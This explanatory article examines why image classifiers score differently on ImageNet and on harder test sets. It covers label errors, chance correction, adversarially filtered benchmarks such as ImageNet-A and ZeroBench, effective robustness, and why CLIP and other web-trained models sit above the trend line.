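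Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80%, and each gets right every image that the weaker ones do. All three are right on 60% of the images, the better two on a further 10%, and the best alone on another 10%. On a new test set, the middle model's lead over the weakest equals the size of the second group, and the best model's lead over the middle one equals the size of the third. If the new set changes the size of both groups by similar factors, plotting the models' new scores against their old ones gives points close to a straight line.

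Both conditions are necessary. In one of Mania and Sra's examples, the models' mistakes overlap perfectly, but in the new set the second group makes up 40% of the images and the third group is gone. The scores become 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts the middle model 20 points off the line through the other two. In another example, the models make their mistakes independently, and the shift is about as large as the one measured between ImageNet and ImageNetV2. The scores become 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, and the middle model is 16.3 points off the line. With perfect overlap, the same shift could move it at most 5.5 points off the line.

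This argument doesn't assume bell curves, and it casts some doubt on whether the probit scale is special. For the ImageNet models, a straight line through the raw accuracies misses by up to 4.4 points, while a probit line misses by no more than 1 point and has an R² of 0.998. But two straight pieces joined together fit almost as well, with an R² of 0.997, and Mania and Sra suspect that the excellent probit fit may be partly luck. Their own account gives only a weak guarantee for CIFAR-10, where some small groups of images nearly triple in size on the new set, and it doesn't explain why the models are so similar.

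A bounded scale limits how large a gap can be near the top, but it doesn't force models onto a line. In Miller and colleagues' exception, the tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital, models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95% on the new ones.

### Guessing and the bottom of the scale

Scores rarely start at zero. A model that guesses blindly among ten classes is right 10% of the time, and on a question with two possible answers it is right half the time. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest, with a chance c of guessing correctly, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)c. Solving for k gives the usual correction for chance:

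k = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c)

Different chance levels can create a gap on their own. Suppose a model solves 60% of the questions on each of two tests and picks at random on the rest. If the first test has four options per question and the second has ten, it will score 70% on the first and 64% on the second. A later model that solves 95% of the questions will score 96.3% and 95.5%. The gap falls from 6 points to less than 1, although each model solves the same share of questions on both tests.

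When both tests have the same chance level, c, correcting for guessing multiplies every gap by 1 / (1 − c). This doubles gaps on two-option questions and barely changes them on ImageNet, where blind guessing is right 0.1% of the time. On CIFAR-10, gaps of 12.5 and 2.9 points become 13.9 and 3.2, and the probit gaps become 0.47 and 0.46, so guessing doesn't explain the narrowing there. The correction is crude because it assumes blind guessing, and a model that can rule out some options guesses correctly more often than that.

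### Wrong labels and the top of the scale

Labelling errors lower the score that a perfect model would get, and two test sets may have different amounts of error. Suppose a perfect model would score 91% on an easier set and 96% on a harder one. As models improve, the gap must shrink to zero and then turn negative, even if the harder set's images remain more difficult to recognise. If the harder set has the worse labels, some gap will remain however good models become.

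*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) describes several faults in ImageNet's labels. Each photograph has one label even if it shows several objects. The original annotators judged one proposed label at a time, so they accepted "passenger car" for what was plainly a school bus. Some classes are duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". The team used a varied group of models to propose labels for the validation photographs. Where the models and the original label didn't all agree, five people judged each proposal. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs. The team dropped the other 3,163 photographs, which were left with no label.

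The new scheme counts a model's answer as correct if it matches any of a photograph's labels. The original ImageNet labels, scored as if they were a model's answers, get 90.0%. Two models from 2019 scored slightly higher, at about 90.5%.

Recent progress also looks smaller on the new labels. Each point gained on the old labels went with a gain of 0.86 points on the new ones in the less accurate half of the models, but 0.51 in the more accurate half. Some slowdown is expected as scores approach 100%, but it also appears on the probit scale. On that scale, models improved about 1.1 times as much on the new labels as on the old from AlexNet to ResNet-50, but 0.75 times as much from ResNet-50 to Noisy Student, the best single model (these ratios are also calculated from the published accuracies).

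Beyer and colleagues attribute part of this to models learning patterns specific to the original labels. Most photographs labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the original label about 30% of the time, but Noisy Student matched it 71% of the time. These gains don't carry over to a test set whose labels follow different patterns.

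Two years later, in *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022), five experts reviewed every apparent mistake made by a stronger model. The model scored 89.5% on the original labels and 96.3% on a 20,000-photograph subset that allows several correct labels. Of its 676 apparent mistakes on the subset, the experts judged 298 to be correct answers, unclear cases or faults in the label. This raised the score to 97.9%, so the ceiling had hidden real progress. But about 40% of the other 378 mistakes were major, meaning that a person who understood the classes would find them obviously wrong. The mix was nearly the same on ImageNetV2, where about 41% were major, which suggests that the harder set mostly produces more of the same errors.

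In the most thorough audit so far, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, August 2026), seven trained annotators relabelled the whole validation set. The audit found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, counting the 3.8% of photographs that show nothing from any ImageNet class. A third of the photographs have more than one valid label, about twice the share that Beyer and colleagues found. An earlier paper, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), relabelled 625 of the classes and found several valid labels on roughly 40% of the photographs. These shares depend on how small or marginal an object annotators are willing to count. The annotators in the full audit were not wildlife experts and could see suggestions from models, and a second round of checks was still under way.

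If the audit is right, the original label is valid for 43,964 of the 50,000 photographs, so a model that always gave a valid label could score at most 88% on the original answer key. A model can score higher only by reproducing some of the key's errors, and the model that Vasudevan and colleagues examined had already scored 89.5%.

The audit's results show the same thing. On the 48,114 photographs that have a valid class, a model that always gave a valid label would score at most 91.4% against the original labels, because 4,150 of those labels are wrong. EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's labels, scores 91.3%, even though it also makes mistakes on photographs whose original labels are correct. It must therefore have given the original wrong label on at least 1,370 of the 4,150 mislabelled photographs, or about a third. The training photographs were labelled by the same process, so EVA-02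 probably learned many of these errors from them.

Models that don't learn from ImageNet's labels don't get this help. GPT-5.4, a general multimodal model, scores 72.5% on the original labels and 77.6% on the corrected ones, while EVA-02 stays at about 91%. Correcting only ImageNet's labels would therefore widen the gap between GPT-5.4's scores on ImageNet and any harder set by about 5 points, and leave EVA-02's gap almost unchanged.

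The harder sets also contain errors. Volkov and colleagues looked at photographs on which GPT-5.4 and a second, quite different model gave the same answer. That answer differed from the corrected labels on 4.7% of these photographs in ImageNet, and from the existing labels on 11.2% in ImageNetV2. From the difference, they estimate that at least 436 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 labels are wrong. Similarly, they estimate that at least 433 of ImageNet-A's 7,500 labels are wrong. Both estimates assume that the two models, when they agree, are as reliable on the harder photographs as on ImageNet's. That seems doubtful for sets on which models do worse, so the true numbers could be lower.

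Even a few wrong labels can distort a comparison when scores are high. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the labels are wrong in both CIFAR-10 and its rebuilt version, and that models never reproduce these errors. Dividing each score by 99% to correct for this leaves the probit gap for random features at about 0.46 but raises PyramidNet's from 0.45 to 0.70. The gap in skill between the two sets would then have widened during the years when the gap in points shrank.

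## Test sets built from the failures of existing models

Some harder benchmarks start with very low scores because their builders kept only the images that an existing model got wrong, a method called adversarial filtering. ImageNet-A is the best-known example in image classification. The networks of 2019 got about 2% on it, while ordinary networks usually get at least 90% on standard ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. Later models improved far faster on ImageNet-A than on unfiltered sets, and much of that speed can come from the filtering.

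### From 81,413 dragonflies to 80

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A in five steps:

1. They chose 200 ImageNet classes that a good model shouldn't confuse. They avoided rare classes, objects that had changed since 2012 (such as the iPod), common backdrops such as valleys, and groups that tend to appear together, such as sinks and medicine cabinets.
2. They downloaded images that users had already labelled or tagged, mainly from Flickr and from iNaturalist, a website where people post and identify wildlife. ImageNet's own test set was too small, and some classes would have had no images left after filtering.
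3. They ran two slightly different ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each image. They deleted the image if either network got any crop right or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.
4. They kept at most 15 examples of each confusion, such as a Persian cat classified as a lynx, so that a few common mistakes wouldn't fill the set.
5. Graduate students who had memorised the classes picked out clear photographs that showed only one of them.

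For the dragonfly class, the team downloaded 81,413 photographs. The ResNet-50 filter removed 89% of them as too easy, leaving 8,925, and the limit on repeated confusions reduced those to 1,452. From these the students chose 80, about one in a thousand of the photographs downloaded, though they could have found hundreds more with more time.

The two filtering networks score zero on these images by construction. A new ResNet-50 trained from scratch scored 2.17%, and the older AlexNet and VGG-19 scored 1.77% and 2.11%. Random guessing among 200 classes would score 0.5%.

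### The bend at ResNet-50

On most harder test sets, a single trend line fits both weak and strong models. On ImageNet-A, Taori and colleagues found that the trend bends sharply at ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy. Models that do worse than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance on ImageNet-A. For models that do better, each extra point on ImageNet goes with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A. The corresponding gain is only about 1.1 points on ImageNetV2, whose images were not filtered by whether a model misclassified them.

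The ceiling at 100% can't explain such a steep rise. If a model scored 90% on the ImageNet photographs and 2.17% on ImageNet-A, and its probit gap stayed constant, a rise to 95% on ImageNet would raise its ImageNet-A score to only 4.9%. If it instead gained 8 points on ImageNet-A for each point on ImageNet, its ImageNet-A score would rise by 40 points, to about 42%.

Taori and colleagues point to a similar case in language. Swag, a test of common sense about everyday situations, also went through adversarial filtering. When it came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, a new language model, BERT, scored 86%. Taori and colleagues conclude that adversarial filtering can produce tests that are hard only for a particular class of existing models.

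### Why scores on a filtered set rise so fast

Suppose model A gets 900 of 1,000 photographs right, and the builders of a new benchmark keep the 100 it got wrong. The table compares A with two other invented models.

| Model | Errors in the whole pool | Of these, errors that A also makes | Score on the whole pool | Score on A's 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 90% | 0% |
| B | 100 | 70 | 90% | 30% |
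| C | 50 | 45 | 95% | 55% |

B is no better than A. It leads by 30 points on the new benchmark only because the builders included 30 photographs that A alone gets wrong. B also gets 30 photographs wrong that A gets right, but the builders left those out. If they had filtered with B instead, A would lead by 30 points.

C is better than A, but the filtered benchmark greatly magnifies the improvement. C gains 5 points on the whole pool and 55 on A's failures. The size of this effect is easiest to see when a stronger model gets right everything that the filtering model does, plus some more. If a is the filtering model's accuracy on the pool and x is the stronger model's, then:

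score on the filtered set = (x − a) / (1 − a)

If the filtering model's accuracy *a* is 90%, each point gained on the pool above that level adds 10 points on the filtered set. A weaker model scores zero on the filtered set if it gets right only images that the filtering model also gets right. Plotted against accuracy on the pool, accuracy on the filtered set is then flat up to the filtering model's accuracy and rises steeply above it, much like the line Taori and colleagues found.

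The match is only rough, because ImageNet-A's photographs come from a different pool than ImageNet's, and its builders removed near misses and picked the final images by hand. But the formula's assumption is realistic. Mania and Sra found that, among the ImageNet models they compared, stronger models seldom miss images that weaker ones get right. A slope of 8 or more could therefore appear even if newer models had no special ability to handle unusual images.

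Filtering also concentrates labelling errors. If 10 of the 1,000 photographs have wrong labels, model A will probably "fail" on all 10, along with about 99 of the correctly labelled ones. The share of wrong labels then rises from 1% in the pool to 9% in the filtered set. The graduate students' review should have removed most of these errors from ImageNet-A. Even so, Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 433 labels are wrong, almost 6% of the set.

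### How much of the difficulty was peculiar to ResNet-50

The invented model B gained 30 points from not sharing A's mistakes. On ImageNet-A, the comparable effect seems to have been small for networks of the same generation. The retrained ResNet-50 had a different random start from the filtering networks, and VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 have different designs. If many of the images were hard only for the two filtering networks, these three should have classified many of them correctly, but they all scored about 2%. The strict filter may be one reason. If ResNet-50 had misclassified an image only by chance, it would probably have classified it correctly on one of the ten crops, and the filter would have removed the image.

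Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate images and found mistakes that many networks could plausibly share, since networks that learn from the same photographs can pick up the same misleading associations. Networks associate wood with nails, snow with shovels and bird feeders with hummingbirds, even when the picture shows something else. They also classified frames of one swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel, among other things.

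A model's mistakes don't always carry over to other models. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a language test on which the examples BERT got wrong were not reliably difficult for GPT-1, a weaker model. They therefore did not assume that other networks would misclassify images chosen because ResNet-50 got them wrong.

The scores Hendrycks and colleagues reported for later and larger models show what did help. In the table, "ImageNet" means the usual 1.3 million training photographs.

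| Model | Training data | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Places365, a collection of scenes, then ImageNet | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | ImageNet, with parts of images pasted into others | 7.3% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-21K, about 14 million images, then ImageNet | 11.4% |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 6.1% |
| Res2Net-50 | ImageNet | 14.6% |
| Res2Net-152 | ImageNet | 22.4% |
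| DeiT-base | ImageNet, with heavy distortion and mixing of images | 28.2% |

Res2Net is a ResNet with redesigned building blocks. DeiT is a vision transformer, which lacks the convolutions that the other networks use. Although they were trained on no more photographs than ResNet-50, these designs gained more than ResNet-50 did when it was trained on ten times as much data. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that better designs are a promising way to make models more robust.

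That comparison may be unfair, because the experiments on extra data and image distortion all used ResNet-50, the design used to select the images. If models of the same design share more of their mistakes, ImageNet-A favours Res2Net and DeiT over the models in those experiments. VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 show that a different design isn't enough by itself for a high score, but they are also not especially accurate on ImageNet. The scores don't show how much of DeiT's 28.2% comes from better vision and how much from making different mistakes from ResNet-50. Part of it may also come from DeiT's training, which included Mixup, a way of blending training images that raised a ResNet-50's score by about 4 points.

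Training on a few thousand such images didn't help. Hendrycks and colleagues continued training a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A, and it still scored below 2% on the remaining 20%. Its five best guesses included the right answer less than 5% of the time. The images apparently have little in common that a network could learn quickly, so the later gains probably didn't come from training on a small number of similar images.

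### Newer filters and newer models

By 2023, the older sets were much less demanding for models trained on images and captions from the internet. *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) tested models on many zoomed-in views of each image. With the best zoom, the older sets were still hard for models trained on ImageNet, but no longer for internet-trained models such as CLIP. Choosing the best zoom requires knowing the answer, so this overstates what CLIP could do unaided. But it suggests that many of the images were hard because of their framing. For instance, ObjectNet is supposed to test unusual poses, but cluttered backgrounds caused many of the errors.

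ImageNet-Hard therefore applied a stricter filter to a stronger model. It kept images that CLIP-ViT-L/14, one of the best versions of CLIP, misclassified in all 324 zoomed views, so that model scores zero on them when tested with the same views. Few of these errors can come from an unlucky crop, because the model had so many attempts. But the selection still depends on one model's weaknesses, and a model with different training could do much better on these images without being more accurate overall.

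ZeroBench, released in early 2025, is a set of 100 questions about images, designed to be impossible for the multimodal models of the time. A typical question shows a photograph of a menu and asks for the total cost of ordering one of everything. In the first results, all 20 models scored 0% when they gave one answer per question and always chose the most probable next word.

The zeros understate what the models could do. Nineteen of the models also answered each question five times with some randomness. Gemini 2 Flash Thinking got at least one correct answer on 7 of the 100 questions, and most of the others did so on one to three. The 19 models had 32 such cases in total, so a single random answer per question from each model would have produced at least six correct answers on average, compared with none in the first run.

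That pattern would arise if the designers had dropped every question that a model answered correctly in the first run. It could also arise because a correct answer that a model gives only occasionally is probably not its most likely answer. In either case, a model can score above zero on a second try without having improved. No model got any question right all five times, so these successes were unreliable.

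The questions also have many steps, so scores stay low until a model is fairly good at each step, and then rise quickly. ZeroBench includes 334 subquestions that cover the steps, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, got 24.3% of them right. If a question has three independent steps and a model gets each one right 24% of the time, it will answer 1.4% of such questions correctly. At 80% per step, it will answer 51% correctly.

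By 2026, scores were much higher, but the scoring method had also changed. *Kimi K3*, the model card for an open-weight model, lists results for five recent models and counts a question as solved if any of five attempts is correct. It gives two scores per model, apparently the first without software tools and the second with them. Claude Fable 5 scored 23% and 46%, the highest second score of the five. Kimi K3 scored 23% and 41%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 17% and 35%.

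The closest comparison is between 23% and the 7% that Gemini 2 Flash Thinking reached with five attempts, a gain of 16 points. Comparing 46% with the original 0% would give a gain of 46 points. Even the 23% and 7% scores may have been marked differently. ZeroBench's original code requires an answer to match the answer key exactly, apart from capital letters, while Meta's *Muse Spark eval methodology* describes using a second language model to judge whether an answer agrees with the key.

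Scores on the ARC-AGI benchmarks have risen even faster, but they are weak evidence about vision. In the first version, each puzzle shows pairs of small coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 uses harder rules in the same format, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions. People solve all of these by looking at them, but models usually receive the grids as rows of numbers, with a number for each colour, so they can succeed without interpreting an image.

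People can solve every ARC-AGI-3 game, while the best AI model scored 0.50% when the benchmark was released in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*, as revised in April. In September, OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% for its new model in the launch announcement *GPT-6 Astra*. The foundation also measured 99.9% when it ran the model with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks. It measured 62.7% with the standard software it uses to compare companies' models, as reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Even 62.7% is a very large gain in six months, but the gain is mostly in reasoning and planning.

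### Separating the filter's effect from real gains

The simplest check is to test the same models on an unfiltered sample from the same source. For ImageNet-A's dragonflies, researchers could draw 80 photographs at random from the 81,413 downloads, check the labels by hand and test every model on both these and the 80 filtered photographs. The drop in accuracy from ImageNet to the random sample would measure the difference between sources, and the further drop to the filtered photographs would measure the effect of the filtering. In the invented example, this check shows that B is no better than A and that C is better by 5 points.

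Hendrycks and colleagues measured how different ImageNet-A looks from ImageNet, using a statistic that compares the features a neural network extracts from two sets of images. The distance was about 50, compared with about 1 between ImageNet's validation and test sets. But they measured only the images left after the selection, so the result can't show how much of the difference was already present in the downloaded images.

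Another check is to collect each model's failures from the same pool and test the other model on them. A and B would each get 30% on the other's failures, so neither is ahead. C gets 55% on A's failures, while A gets 10% on C's (5 of 50). This imbalance shows a real improvement, although the size of the imbalance also depends on how accurate the two models are on the pool.

Filtering against several different kinds of models also reduces the influence of any one design, because an image stays only if every model fails on it. A new model that differs from the whole group could still benefit, and real gains would look even larger on the remaining images. Builders who want such a set for its difficulty can publish scores on a random sample of the discarded images alongside it. ZeroBench's subquestions could serve a similar purpose, because the first 20 models scored between 3% and 24% on them,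 which provides a baseline above zero for measuring later progress.

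## Broader training data and models above the trend line

A model's accuracy on the easier test set predicts its accuracy on most harder ones. A few models do clearly better than predicted, and most of them learned from far more varied images than ImageNet contains. The best known, CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, matched a standard network on ImageNet and beat it by 35 points on ImageNet-Sketch. Because the two models score the same on ImageNet, the ceiling at 100% can't explain the difference.

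### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues measure how far a model lies above the trend line with a quantity they call effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁(f) and acc₂(f) are the accuracies of model f on the easier and harder sets, and β is the function that predicts the second accuracy from the first. A model on the trend line has a ρ of zero.

To find β, they use only standard models, which are trained on the usual ImageNet photographs without any technique to make the models more robust. They convert each accuracy a to its logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), fit a straight line to the logits, and convert the line's predictions back into percentages.

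Four networks from Recht and colleagues' ImageNetV2 results are enough to show how this works. A least-squares line through the converted scores of AlexNet, VGG-19, ResNet-152 and PNASNet is:

logit of ImageNetV2 accuracy = 0.913 × logit of ImageNet accuracy − 0.478

Noisy Student, which learned from 300 million Google images as well as ImageNet, scores 88.3% on ImageNet and 80.8% on ImageNetV2. Its effective robustness takes three steps to calculate:

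1. The logit of 88.3% is ln(0.883 / 0.117), or 2.02.
2. The line predicts 0.913 × 2.02 − 0.478 = 1.37 on ImageNetV2, which is the logit of 79.7%.
3. ρ is therefore 80.8 − 79.7 = 1.1 points.

Taori and colleagues also find a 1.1-point advantage for Noisy Student, using a line fitted to 78 standard models. A standard model with the same ImageNet accuracy would lose 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, and Noisy Student loses 7.5.

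A technique can have a positive ρ and still lower accuracy on both sets, so Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, which is the accuracy on the harder set with the technique minus the accuracy without it. One of their tests compares a model's accuracy on a single video frame with its accuracy on the worst of the neighbouring frames. Adversarially trained models had an average ρ of 6.7 points on this test, but the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than an ordinary ResNet-50.

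### What helped among 204 models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, some with new photographs and some with artificially altered ones. The models included 86 built with a robustness technique and 30 trained on much more data than usual.

The techniques barely raised accuracy on new photographs above what the trend line predicts, even when they worked well on altered images. Among the non-standard models, the correlation between effective robustness on artificially corrupted images and on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24. For images altered to fool the model, it was −0.05. One network trained on pictures with altered colour saturation lost 1% of accuracy when the test images had altered saturation, compared with 12% for an ordinary network. On the video test, it lost 18% and the ordinary network lost 19%.

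More training data was the only thing that helped on several kinds of new images, and the gains were small and uneven.

| Model | Extra training data | ImageNet accuracy | ρ on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet's larger collection, 11,000 classes | 76.2% | 2.1 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 1 billion Instagram images | 82.7% | 1.6 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million Google images | 88.3% | 1.1 |
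| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million Google images | 79.2% | −0.2 |

The last two models used the same extra images, but only one ended up above the line. The amount of data alone doesn't seem to matter either. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on as little as a thirty-second of ImageNet, or on only some of its classes, accuracy fell but effective robustness didn't change. They suggested that the variety or quality of the labels might matter, and concluded in 2020 that closing the gaps would probably require new algorithms.

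Extra data helped much more on ImageNet-R, the set of paintings, toys and other renditions, where ρ reached 29.1 points. The Instagram images may have included many renditions, but Taori and colleagues didn't know how many. A network trained without extra data, but adversarially and with a design that filters noise from its internal signals, also got above the line on this set, with a ρ of 22.7 points. It was 5.7 points more accurate there than the same network without these changes.

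### CLIP and a ResNet with the same ImageNet score

CLIP learned from 400 million images paired with text from the web. According to OpenAI's 2021 announcement, *CLIP*, its training task was to pick out which of 32,768 text snippets belonged to a given image. One network turns the image into a list of numbers, and a second does the same for each text. Training adjusts both networks so that the lists point in similar directions for a matching image and text, but not for other combinations.

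The same comparison can classify images. A researcher writes a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each class, and CLIP chooses the class whose phrase matches the image best. This is called zero-shot classification because the model was not trained on the benchmark's own labelled images.

OpenAI compared CLIP with a ResNet-101 that has the same ImageNet accuracy.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP | CLIP's lead in points |
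|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0.0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

On the four-network line, a model with 76.2% on ImageNet would score 64.2% on ImageNetV2. The ResNet-101 is almost exactly on that line. CLIP is 5.9 points above it, more than five times as far above it as Noisy Student is.

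The result holds on the probit scale as well as the logit scale. The probit gap between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 is 0.35 for the ResNet-101, about the same as for earlier ImageNet networks, but 0.19 for CLIP. The gap between ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch is 1.38 for the ResNet-101 and 0.45 for CLIP. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the probit gap hardly changed as models improved.

ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet cover fewer classes than ImageNet, which is partly why CLIP scores higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet. CLIP's leads over the ResNet-101 are still meaningful, since both models were tested on the same images. But its lead on ImageNet-A is probably inflated, because that set was filtered using ResNet-50, a shallower version of ResNet-101.

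### Varied images or captions

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, so its scores alone don't show why it did so well. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined five possible causes: the number of training images, the kinds of images, the training captions, the phrases used for classification, and the contrastive training method, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes others apart. They ruled out the number of images based on the subset experiments by Taori and colleagues and by Miller and colleagues.

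"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tested whether training on captions explains CLIP's position above the trend line. To get images with both labels and captions, it recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training photographs. The text includes the name of the correct class for 94% of them. It then trained one network on the captions, using CLIP's method, and another on the usual labels, with the same photographs for both. The two kinds of model followed roughly the same trend line on the harder sets, and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP.

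The benefit of language might only appear after training on hundreds of millions of captions, which this experiment couldn't reproduce. Fang and colleagues therefore took the text network from OpenAI's trained CLIP model, combined it with an untrained image network, and trained the pair on the captioned ImageNet photographs. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues also ran the opposite test, keeping CLIP-style data but removing nearly all the language. They used YFCC-15M, about 15 million Flickr photographs with English text. First, they trained a network on the photographs alone, by having it match altered versions of the same picture. They then labelled about 1.7 million of the photographs by searching the text for the names of ImageNet classes, discarding any photograph that matched no class or more than one, and trained the network on these labels as an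 ordinary classifier.

| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy | Average on the harder sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's method, with all the captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images alone, then labels from word matches | 35.7% | 18.8% |

Both models had similar effective robustness, and both were above the trend line for models trained on ImageNet. So a model can get this advantage from the images without learning to process captions.

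Neither prompts nor contrastive training explained CLIP's robustness either. Fang and colleagues tried over a hundred combinations of phrases and class names with a trained CLIP model. Some raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and replacing some of the model's answers with random guesses would have had the same effect. Models trained on ImageNet with contrastive methods had little or no effective robustness.

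Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the kinds of images it learned from. If they are right, captions help indirectly, by making it much easier to collect a large and varied set of images from the web, since nobody has to sort them into a fixed list of classes.

The evidence is strong for the models the researchers could train, but the YFCC-15M models score less than 40% on ImageNet, about half of what OpenAI's best-known CLIP model gets. Captions could matter more at a larger scale. The experiments also don't identify which property of the YFCC-15M images helps, which could be their subjects, their styles, or the way people frame photographs for Flickr. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) disagrees about captions and argues that they do contribute to robustness.

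Independent evidence suggests that a model doesn't need captions to be above the trend line. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) tested BiT, a network trained to sort Google's image collection into classes. They matched Google's classes to similar ones in ImageNet and tested the network without training it on ImageNet. Its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points below that of the best zero-shot CLIP model, but its effective robustness was the same.

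In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) compared the internals of 16 robust CLIP models, including some trained on newer public web collections, with those of ordinary models of the same designs trained only on ImageNet. Many of the robust models, but none of the ordinary ones, had a few internal values far larger than the rest. The robust models also represented many distinct visual concepts, but so did the non-robust models that Fang and colleagues had trained on captioned ImageNet photographs. Captions may therefore increase the number of concepts a network represents without improving its accuracy on unfamiliar images. The unusually large values can help identify a robust model, but the comparison doesn't show that they cause the robustness.

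### How fine-tuning removes the advantage

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an already trained model on a more specific dataset. Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned models on ImageNet and measured their effective robustness after each pass through the training images. Effective robustness rose, peaked partway through, and then declined for models that had first been trained on a large and varied dataset. By the end, none remained on ImageNetV2, but some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Models that started with random settings never had much effective robustness.

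The peak was higher for larger models and for models pretrained on larger and more varied datasets. At the peak, models also correctly classified about a tenth of the images that every other model in the comparison got wrong. This fits Mania and Sra's explanation of the trend lines, in which a model can leave the line if the images it gets right differ from those other models get right.

A model can lose effective robustness (ρ) while becoming more accurate on both sets, as happened in these experiments. Suppose fine-tuning raised CLIP from 76.2% to 85% on ImageNet and from 70.1% to 75.1% on ImageNetV2. Its gap would widen from 6.1 points to 9.9. Its effective robustness would fall from 5.9 points to zero, because the four-network line predicts 75.1% on ImageNetV2 for a model with 85% on ImageNet.

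In a more extreme case, OpenAI trained a simple classifier on ImageNet using features CLIP had already learned. This raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by almost 10 points but did not improve its average accuracy on seven other datasets that test robustness. OpenAI compares standard models to students who prepare for an exam by studying only past questions. Some of what a model gains from ImageNet training is evidently specific to ImageNet, and the patterns Beyer and colleagues described in the original labels are one likely example.

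Fine-tuning may also explain why extra data helped so little in Taori and colleagues' collection. Most of those models had finished their training on ImageNet, which could have removed much of the advantage gained from the extra images. But when Crabbé and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models on ImageNet, nearly all of them stayed above the trend line on average across five harder sets. Andreassen and colleagues had also found that some of the advantage remained on two of those sets, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet.

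### Near copies and similar images in web data

Web data could also help simply because it includes the test images or very similar ones. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) studies CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images.

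Researchers found near copies of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch's images in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's own training set. Even if a model classified all of these sketches correctly only because it had seen copies, its score would rise by at most 3.1 points. If OpenAI's training data contained a similar share, near copies could explain less than a tenth of CLIP's 35-point lead on ImageNet-Sketch.

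ImageNet's training set contains near copies of 2.67% of the ImageNet validation photographs, while LAION-400M contains near copies of only 0.14%. This overlap slightly raises the scores of ImageNet-trained models on ImageNet, the easier benchmark, and so makes the gap between their easier and harder benchmark scores look wider.

Training images that are similar to the test images matter more than exact copies. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used a CLIP model to measure how similar each test image was to its nearest match in the training data. The model they tested got 35% of the sketches right when nothing in the training data was very similar, and up to 69% when the data contained a copy. This comparison could mislead, because the objects that people draw most often may also be the easiest to recognise. They therefore trained new models with some images removed from the data. Removing the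 images closest to ImageNet-Sketch reduced accuracy on it much faster than removing the same number at random.

Their main experiment removed LAION's advantage over ImageNet in a more targeted way:

1. For each test image, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set.
2. They deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to the test image than that one.
3. They trained a new CLIP model on what was left and tested it on the same test set.

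After the deletions, the test images had no closer match in LAION than in ImageNet. Accuracy fell by about 11% on ImageNet-Sketch and 6% on ImageNet-R in relative terms, so a model that had scored 50% on the sketches would score about 44.5%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that very similar training images can't be the main reason for CLIP's high scores, and that something else about the web data must help the model learn.

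The size of the training set is an unlikely explanation. In another experiment, the same team kept only the 100 million LAION images most relevant to six ImageNet-based test sets, a quarter of the collection. A model trained on these images did about as well as one trained on twice as many.

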